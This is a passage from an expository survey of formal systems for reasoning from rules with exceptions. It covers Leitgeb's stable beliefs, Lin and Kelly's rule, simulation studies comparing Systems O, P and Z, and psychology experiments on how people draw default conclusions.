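Hannes Leitgeb looks for a connection between belief and probability that works for every distribution. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, analyses the version Leitgeb published in 2013. A proposition is *stable* at threshold t if its probability stays above t when we learn anything consistent with it. Under Leitgeb's rule, a person believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it.

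A proposition H is stable when each world in H is more than t/(1 − t) times as probable as all the worlds outside H together. At t = 1/2 this factor is one, and in a big-stepped distribution the most probable world passes the test by itself. In a fair lottery, no group of tickets passes unless it contains all of them, because any ticket outside the group is as probable as each ticket inside. We then believe only that some ticket will win, and Kyburg's contradiction does not arise. But what we believe depends on which possibilities we distinguish. If we ask only whether ticket 7 wins, it wins with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.9, so we believe that it loses.

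Stable beliefs are closed under And by definition. They also satisfy rational monotony, which thresholds violate. However, they do not always allow reasoning by cases. In Mierzewski's example, an urn contains four red balls, three green and three blue. Someone draws a ball at random, and t is 1/2.

- If we learn that the ball is green, we believe that it is not blue.
- If we learn that it is not green, red has a probability of 4/7, so we believe that it is red and therefore not blue.
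- If we learn nothing, no proposition stronger than "red, green or blue" is stable, so we don't believe that it is not blue.

So we know that we would come to believe "not blue" whichever answer we got to the question "is it green?", yet we don't believe it now. The two cases are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so this violates even exclusive Or, a rule that holds at every threshold on the plain threshold reading. The urn poses no problem for that reading, since "not blue" has a probability of 0.7.

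Cut fails too. With three worlds of probability 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, we believe that one of the first two is actual. If we then learn that this is true, the first world's probability rises to 0.53 and we believe that it is the actual one, so learning something we already believed has given us a new belief. This can't happen with a ranking function, because ruling out worlds above rank 0 doesn't change which worlds have rank 0.

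For this reason, no ordering of worlds by plausibility can reproduce stable beliefs. A plan of belief change specifies what a person would believe after learning each possible piece of evidence. Mierzewski's representation theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a plan to come from some probability distribution by Leitgeb's rule. Stable belief satisfies all of System O except exclusive Or, and only a much weaker relative of Or holds. The theorem's conditions do not mention probabilities, but they include a variant of axioms that Dana Scott devised for comparing probabilities. Mierzewski admits that the conditions are much less "qualitative" than the usual theories of belief revision.

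Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly make the opposite choice. Under their rule, we reject a world if it is less than 1/q times as probable as the most probable one, where q is a number we choose in advance. This rule yields exactly System P, including Or, but not rational monotony.

| | Fixed threshold | Leitgeb's stable beliefs | Lin and Kelly's rule | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | no | yes | yes | yes |
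| Cautious monotony | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cut | no | no | yes | yes |
| Or, for exclusive cases | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Or, in general | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rational monotony | no | yes | no | yes |

The last column is not available to everyone who starts from probabilities. Lin and Kelly proved that, given some modest assumptions, no rule for turning probabilities into beliefs can satisfy both Or and rational monotony for all distributions if the beliefs must keep matching the probabilities as evidence comes in. Leitgeb later relaxed the connection between belief and probability, so that a person's strongest belief must be stable but need not be the strongest stable proposition. Beliefs can then be revised as in a ranking, but the person's threshold for belief may have to change when evidence arrives, and Mierzewski doubts that there is an independent reason for such a change.

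Lin and Kelly's rule has its own drawback, because it compares worlds one at a time. Suppose one person holds two tickets in a lottery and a thousand others hold one each. With q = 1.5, we believe that the person with two tickets will win, although the probability is about 0.002. John Venn discussed a case of this kind in 1876 and considered it an error to accept an alternative just because it is more plausible than each of the others. A ranking function can lead to the same mistake if a thousand worlds of rank 1 are together more probable than a single world of rank 0.

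Whether losing Or is a problem depends on how the rules are read. Mierzewski suggests that the urn example seems less paradoxical if "if green, not blue" describes what we would believe after *learning* that the ball is green. Kraus and colleagues excluded rules of that kind when they defended Or, so their defence still holds for general rules, such as those about birds. Leitgeb's theory is a better account of how someone's opinions change than of what a list of general rules implies.

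### Trying the systems on random distributions

In practice, we might accept a system that sometimes fails if it is right often enough. Schurz and Thorn (2012), in *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference*, tested this with computer simulations. Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, repeated the simulations with an additional way of scoring. Both studies compared System O, System P, System Z and *quasi-classical reasoning*, which treats every rule as a material implication. Each system after the first draws all the conclusions of the one before it and more.

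Each run went as follows:

1. The program created a random probability distribution over the 16 worlds that four basic propositions allow. To do this, it chose 15 conditional probabilities independently, each anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. It picked between one and four rules at random from those whose probability in this distribution reached a set minimum, between 0.5 and 0.9999.
3. Each system drew all the conclusions it could from these rules, out of 464 simple candidates, and stated a lower bound for the probability of each conclusion.
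4. The program compared the stated bounds with the true probabilities.

Each of the 24 combinations of the number of rules and the minimum probability had a thousand runs. For System O, the bound was the probability of the least probable rule used. For the other systems, it was one minus the sum of the errors of the rules used. Two rules with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 give a bound of 0.8 in System O and 0.7 in System P. System P guarantees that its bound is correct, but System Z and quasi-classical reasoning do not.

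The main scores work as follows. The *distance score* is 1/3 minus the distance between the bound and the true probability, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. The *bound score* rewards a correct bound by its size and penalises an excessive one by the amount of the excess. The *betting score*, new in 2013, is the average profit of someone who buys a bet on the conclusion whenever a randomly chosen price is below the stated bound. Here are three examples, with an if-part that is certain to be true:

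| Stated bound | True probability | Distance score | Bound score | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.017 | 0.600 | 0.390 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.323 | −0.010 | 0.451 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.167 | −0.500 | −0.045 |

It makes sense to use more than one score, because the distance score penalises a bound that is correct but loose, and the bound score penalises one that is even slightly too high.

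System Z did best overall. On the distance and bound scores, the conclusions that only quasi-classical reasoning draws lost points on average in all 24 combinations. On the betting score, System Z and quasi-classical reasoning both did considerably better than the two cautious systems, and quasi-classical reasoning often had the highest total when the rules were not very reliable. But this was mostly because the betting score rewards any definite conclusion. Thorn and Schurz calculated that assigning a bound of 1/2 to all 464 candidates, without looking at the rules, would score more per conclusion than the extra conclusions of quasi-classical reasoning but less than those of System Z. They infer that a better system than System Z would probably be only slightly bolder.

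In *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance*, Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues compared System Z with a bolder system, a minimal c-representation, which ranks worlds by adding up penalties. They ran 5,000 simulations for each minimum probability, each with four rules. Not counting conclusions that System P already yields, the c-representation drew about 10 per cent more conclusions than System Z when the minimum was 0.5, and about 5 per cent more when it was 0.99. System Z rarely drew a conclusion that the c-representation didn't. The c-representation's additional conclusions were riskier than those the two systems shared.

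Thorn and colleagues also give a reason to want these conclusions, one that is especially strong for ordinary probabilities. Any small class of birds is exceptional in that most birds do not belong to it. If sparrows make up less than a tenth of all birds, "birds are normally not sparrows" is true at a threshold of 0.9. Adding this rule stops System Z from concluding that sparrows fly, just as "birds are normally not red" did for red birds. As we add true rules of this kind, we can draw fewer conclusions about particular birds. Adding up penalties avoids this, since a flightless sparrow breaks two rules and a flying one breaks only one.

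The simulations are evidence about distributions without built-in structure, where no proposition is a natural kind and no rule reflects a cause. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, point out that their earlier method tended to produce distributions with fairly high entropy, and so with few strong regularities. When they varied the entropy, the systems' performance changed. People usually state rules about subjects that have regularities, so the systems may rank differently on those subjects.

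### When a ranking is a safe summary

Thorn and Schurz give a condition under which a single conclusion of System Z is as reliable as a conclusion of System P. Each rule's exceptions must be no more common in the situation we are asking about than in the rule's own class. If the rule is that birds fly and we are asking about red birds, then red birds must fail to fly no more often than birds in general. The condition works because a conclusion of System Z follows in classical logic from the if-part and some of the rules. The conclusion can then be false only where one of those rules has an exception, so its error is at most the sum of the rules' errors.

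We can also ask when *all* the conclusions of a ranking are reliable. Call a ranking safe at threshold t if P(B | A) is at least t whenever the ranking satisfies "if A, normally B" and A has a probability above zero. This is the case exactly when

every world is at least t/(1 − t) times as probable as all higher-ranked worlds together.

This condition is sufficient. Suppose the ranking satisfies "if A, normally B". Then some B-world is among the lowest-ranked A-worlds, and all the exceptions have higher ranks, so that world outweighs them together by the required factor. Conversely, suppose some world w does not outweigh the higher-ranked worlds by that factor. Let A be the proposition that either w or one of those worlds is actual. The ranking then implies that, given A, w is normally actual, but the probability of w given A is below t.

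Apart from borderline cases, the condition holds exactly when the worlds up to any given rank form a stable proposition in Leitgeb's sense. It is much less demanding than big steps, because worlds may share a rank. In Friedman and Halpern's example, we can give rank 0 to the two worlds with probability 0.4 each and rank 1 to the world with probability 0.2. This ranking is safe at any threshold up to 2/3. Safe rankings never yield improbable conclusions, but they can miss probable ones. This ranking, for example, leaves open whether q is true, although q has a probability of 0.6.

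Rounding probabilities to ranks does not by itself make a ranking safe. With ε = 0.1, Darwiche and Goldszmidt's method assigns rank 0 to a probability of 0.11 and rank 1 to a probability of 0.10, although the two are nearly equal. A ranking is safe when there is a wide gap in probability between one rank and the next, and too few worlds at the higher, less probable ranks for their combined probability to close it.

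The island with 1,000 animals shows how a ranking can fail this test and how to repair it. It has 190 flying birds, two penguins and eight other flightless birds, and none of the other 800 animals flies. System Z's ranking for "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" gives flightless birds rank 1 and flying non-birds rank 0, because flying non-birds break no rule. If we learn that an animal is either a flightless bird or a flying non-bird, we therefore conclude that it is a flying non-bird, but the island has none. Adding the rule "flying things are birds" raises flying non-birds to rank 1. This leaves only the 190 flying birds and the 800 flightless non-birds at rank 0, and each group is at least 19 times as large as the ten flightless birds. No animal has rank 2. The new ranking is therefore safe at a threshold of 0.95 for any question about penguins, birds and flight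 that applies to some animal on the island.

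## Experiments on how people reason from rules with exceptions

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people would draw the same conclusions as a system does, mostly in experiments with a few dozen students each. Computer simulations can't answer that question, though they can show how often the system's conclusions are true.

### Penguins under other names

In *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, Ford (2005) points out that asking people whether penguins fly does not test specificity, because they can answer from memory. The paper describes experiments from 2000 in which Ford and Billington used invented plants and animals instead.

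When no rules conflicted, students readily drew conclusions that System Z supports but p-entailment leaves open. When told that all zillos are small plants and that small plants usually grow in deserts, all 19 concluded that a particular zillo was likely to be found in a desert. When told that trendors are usually green animals and that green animals usually live on cliffs, 17 of 19 expected to find a trendor on a cliff.

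The results were very different for problems structured like the penguin example, in which all As are Bs, Bs are usually Cs, and As are usually not Cs. Only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another concluded that an A was probably not a C. Hewson and Vogel's *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* (1994) had reported similarly that people accepted some chaining but did not follow specificity in the way predicted.

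Some students may have declined to draw a conclusion because "usually" allows exceptions. But every A is a B, so learning that an A is a B adds no information and doesn't change the share of As that are not Cs. Interviews revealed other reasons. Some students counted the chains of rules on each side, including chains that did not exist. Others preferred whichever argument contained the word "all", or forgot a premise.

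The students who gave the expected answer showed no sign of using specificity either. They noticed that when all As are Bs and Bs are usually Cs, some Bs may not be As, so perhaps no A is a C. This is also why chaining fails in Adams's logic. Ford tested for this insight separately by asking whether it is possible that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends, if all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends and Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends. The correct answer is yes. A second question put "usually" in the first premise and "all" in the second, which makes the answer no. Four of 17 undergraduates and seven of ten postgraduates and academics got both right, and those who did favoured the expected answer to the penguin problem. This fits the view of Adams and Pearl that precedence follows from what the rules mean, but it also suggests that many people do not see that it follows.

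When an individual belonged to two unrelated classes, so that specificity could not decide between them, the same reasoners preferred the logically stronger argument and answered "can't tell" if the two were equally strong. Unlike System Z, they would presumably leave open whether a penguin in class C flies, since each answer has one rule that directly supports it.

### Percentages in place of "normally"

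People may disagree about an inference because they understand "normally" differently. In *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007) therefore replaced the word with percentages in four experiments with 154 students in Salzburg. In one task, students were told that 89 per cent of the guests at a prom wear glasses and 91 per cent wear a black suit. They then estimated what percentage of the guests with glasses wear a black suit, and could answer with a single figure or a range.

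This is a case of cautious monotony. Of 100 guests, at least 80 must have both glasses and a black suit, and 80 out of 89 is 89.9 per cent, so the correct range is from 89.9 to 100 per cent. A second group was not told how many guests wore glasses. Their task was strengthening the antecedent, for which the correct range is from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Inference | Result |
|---|---|
| Right weakening | 87% of answers within the correct limits; in a later version, 33 of 35 students |
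| Cut | 55% within the limits; in a later version, 66% |
| Cautious monotony | 52% within the limits |
| Strengthening the antecedent (invalid) | 27% gave nearly the whole range |
| Contraposition (invalid) | 35% to 60% gave nearly the whole range |

Pfeifer and Kleiter consider 52 per cent a good result because an answer can relate to the correct limits in six ways, only one of which is right. But in ten of the fourteen tasks on cautious monotony, the upper limit was 100, so no answer could be too high. That left only three possible ways, so guessing would succeed a third of the time in those tasks rather than a sixth.

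For strengthening the antecedent, more than half of the students gave a lower limit of 0 or 1, so they saw that possibly no guest with glasses wore a black suit. But more than half also copied the premise's percentage as their upper limit, missing that every guest with glasses might have worn one.

In the contraposition tasks, students learned, for example, that 93 per cent of red cars were in a certain parking lot, and estimated what percentage of the cars elsewhere were not red. Someone who read the premise as a material implication would have answered 93. Many students instead gave a range that started at 7 or lower and ended at 93 or higher. Castronovo and colleagues write that the few studies of contraposition indicate that most people reject it, and call for experiments on Weak Contraposition, which adds a premise.

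Chaining was the exception. Students learned that 89 per cent of the cars on a parking lot were blue and that 91 per cent of the blue cars had grey tyre caps. If the second figure covers blue cars everywhere, the premises guarantee nothing about how many cars on the lot have grey caps, but students gave narrow ranges or single figures. Pfeifer and Kleiter first suspected a misunderstanding, since a listener would naturally take "the blue cars" to mean those on the lot. That reading would turn the task into a test of the cut rule, and 62 per cent of the answers were correct under that rule.

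They then removed the ambiguity with a new version, in which 99 per cent of the skiers in one cable car wore blue suits and 63 per cent of all the skiers in the resort who wore blue suits were instructors. The ranges were still not significantly wider than for cut. Pfeifer and Kleiter suggest that the conversational reading persisted or that students simplified a problem with three properties. Students may instead have assumed that the skiers in the cable car were typical of the resort. This assumption, which System Z uses to derive that birds are airborne, would also explain the answers about zillos and trendors.

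Percentages also seem to prevent a well-known mistake. In the Linda task, about 80 per cent of people rank "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. In Pfeifer and Kleiter's earlier experiments on the And rule, few answers made this mistake. Pfeifer adds that people may not take the Linda task to be about the probability of a conjunction.

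The disadvantage of percentages is that the tasks become arithmetic. Students can solve them without having any view about what follows from "birds fly".

### Ratings of lawyers and sweet-eaters

In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste asked 88 psychology students in Toulouse to imagine people picked at random from a phone book and rate how possible various descriptions of them were. One question asked how possible it was that Simon A. is a vegetarian and enjoys bullfights, and another asked about a vegetarian who does not enjoy them. The questions used neither percentages nor the word "normally", and students marked their answers on a line without numbers, from "not at all possible" to "entirely possible". The researchers counted a student as accepting "if A, normally B" if the student rated "A and B" as more possible than "A and not B". Ranking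 functions use the same test, except that a more possible case has a lower rank.

The questions came in mixed order, so nobody saw an argument with premises and a conclusion. Da Silva Neves and colleagues checked afterwards whether those who accepted a principle's premises also accepted its conclusion. The last column gives the phi coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always go together.

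| Principle | Conclusion accepted, among those who accepted the premises | Conclusion accepted, among the others | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 61 of 63 | 13 of 25 | 0.55 |
| Cautious monotony | 59 of 63 | 18 of 25 | 0.29 |
| Rational monotony | 47 of 57 | 15 of 31 | 0.36 |
| Or | 50 of 70 | 2 of 18 | 0.49 |

All these associations were statistically significant, as were those for cut (0.32) and right weakening (0.22). But the phi values do not measure how often people broke a principle. Cautious monotony has the lowest value in the table, although only four students violated it. Its conclusion was that lawyers with large incomes do not dye their hair red, which most students believed whether or not they accepted the premises.

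The test of the Or rule used the premises that people who eat a lot of sweets have cavities and that people who rarely brush their teeth do too. Of the 70 students who accepted both premises, 20 did not accept that people who do one or the other have cavities. No ranking function can produce these 20 students' ratings. Treating acceptance as a probability above one half can produce them, because Or can fail under a fixed threshold when the classes overlap. But some of the students may just have found the long question confusing.

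Left logical equivalence could not be tested because of the response scale. Students counted as treating "vegetarian" and "does not eat meat" as equivalent only if they rated every exception as completely impossible. No student accepted both the premises and the conclusion.

The test of rational monotony used the premise that lawyers have large incomes and asked about lawyers who speak Italian. People who consider speaking Italian irrelevant to income will pass this test, but they would also pass a test of unrestricted strengthening. The journal version of the study, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* (2002), therefore reports separately on cases in which strengthening failed. In those cases, the And rule, cut and cautious monotony still held up, while rational monotony was "only plausibly supported". Pfeifer and Kleiter summarize the study more negatively, listing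 rational monotony among the patterns it did not corroborate. Content also mattered, since cut held for one set of statements but not for another.

In *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, Benferhat, Bonnefon and Da Silva Neves (2005) presented the principles as explicit arguments about imaginary life forms from the Arctic Ocean. Pfeifer and Kleiter report that the answers agreed with And, Or, cut, right weakening and left logical equivalence, but were inconclusive for cautious and rational monotony. The support for cautious monotony in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to what students knew about lawyers.

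### "Not normally" and "normally not"

One premise of rational monotony is the denial of a rule, and ordinary language expresses such denials badly. Kuhnmünch and Ragni (2014), in *Can Formal Non-monotonic Systems Properly Describe Human Reasoning?*, asked 26 students in Freiburg whether "the circular figures are not normally green" and "the circular figures normally are not green" are equivalent. Twenty said they were. When "in each case" replaced "normally", 25 of the 26 saw the difference.

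Most of the students took the denial that birds are normally not red to mean that birds normally are red. On that reading, the premise of rational monotony becomes the premise of cautious monotony, so an experiment in plain language can't test the two rules separately. The instructions listed three colours and indicated that there could be more, so the students probably didn't read the denial this way because they assumed that every figure had one of two colours.

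The main part of the experiment tested 24 patterns of inference with statements about the shape, colour and filling of figures made in a factory. Students decided whether any conclusion applied "with certainty" and, if so, assembled it from a list of parts. On average, 58 per cent of the answers agreed with System P and two related systems. Only the And pattern produced the expected conclusion significantly more than half of the time, at 73 per cent. The Or pattern reached 71 per cent. The chained conclusion that System P rejects was drawn by 46 per cent of the students, and significantly fewer than half drew the conclusion that cautious monotony allows.

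These results seem to count against System P, but the task may have contributed to them. Asking students what applies with certainty discourages them from drawing conclusions from rules that have exceptions. Students also had to give the most informative conclusion they could find. Cautious monotony uses the same two premises as the And rule, but its conclusion is weaker than either premise might suggest, so students could pass over it without rejecting it.

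Baker, Denny and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, compared everyday examples with bare letters. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked whether a stated conclusion followed. These are the numbers of people, out of 29, who said yes:

| Principle | Everyday example | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Or | 22 | 17 |
| Cautious monotony | 21 | fewer than half |
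| Rational monotony | 21 | 2 |
| Chaining | 21 | 19 |
| Contraposition | 5 | 12 |

Baker and colleagues count a principle as agreeing with human reasoning if at least half of the people accept it in both forms, a standard they admit is arbitrary. A result of 17 out of 29 could easily come from tossing coins. By their standard, chaining does better than cautious monotony. They discarded their questions on right weakening and the And principle because the wording did not match those principles.

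The drop in rational monotony from 21 to 2 is too large to be chance. With everyday examples, people can judge the conclusion by what they already know, which they can't do with letters. Baker and colleagues also state the principle with a negation in each premise and another in the conclusion, which is hard to follow even for someone who distinguishes "not normally" from "normally not". The result is therefore weak evidence that people reject the principle itself.

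### Do people's answers set the standard?

Researchers disagree about what such data could prove. Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Renée Elio hold that reasoning with exceptions, unlike deduction, has no external standard of correctness, so the right answers are the ones ordinary people give. Kuhnmünch and Ragni agree. In *The Relevance of Formal Logics for Cognitive Logics, and Vice Versa*, Kern-Isberner (2022) adopts a similar rule for logics meant to model human reasoning: "not the logic is the norm, but the human is the norm".

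Ford rejects this view because the interviews revealed mistakes. Counting a chain of rules that does not exist is an error, however many people do it. Ford instead built a formal system, which includes all of System P, on the insights of the better reasoners. But Ford identified those reasoners by their answers to deductive questions, so the standard came from logic and their agreement with it can't be independent support.

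The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments cannot show people to be irrational. He held that people have an underlying competence in reasoning and that their errors come from lapses of memory or attention. He also pointed out that whether an answer counts as an error depends on the norm the experimenter has chosen. Taking up this point, Da Silva Neves and colleagues replace classical logic with System P as the norm, while requiring that a norm be psychologically plausible. Pfeifer and Kleiter propose System P as a theory of the underlying competence.

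A theory of competence risks becoming impossible to refute if every wrong answer counts as a lapse, so it needs evidence of lapses beyond the wrong answers themselves. Ford's interviews provide some, because most students, when Ford asked about a premise they seemed to be ignoring, said they had forgotten it, then tried to take it into account. Equating "not normally" with "normally not" does not look like a lapse, since 20 of 26 people did so when comparing the two sentences directly.

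How much weight people's answers deserve also depends on the conclusion. P-entailment guarantees a limit on a conclusion's error, so if most people gave percentages outside that limit, they would be wrong. No such guarantee covers the conclusion that red birds fly or that penguins have wings. Whether those conclusions follow depends partly on what a speaker who states the rules expects a listener to assume, and people's answers are direct evidence of that. The students who placed zillos in the desert therefore provide evidence for System Z of a kind that p-entailment does not require.

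Experiments can also reveal considerations that the formal systems leave out. Ford reports that Elio and Pelletier found that people who know of one exception to a rule are more likely to expect a similar object to be an exception too. Someone who learns that ostriches cannot fly might reasonably doubt that emus can. System Z has no measure of similarity, so it implies that emus fly unless someone adds a rule about them.
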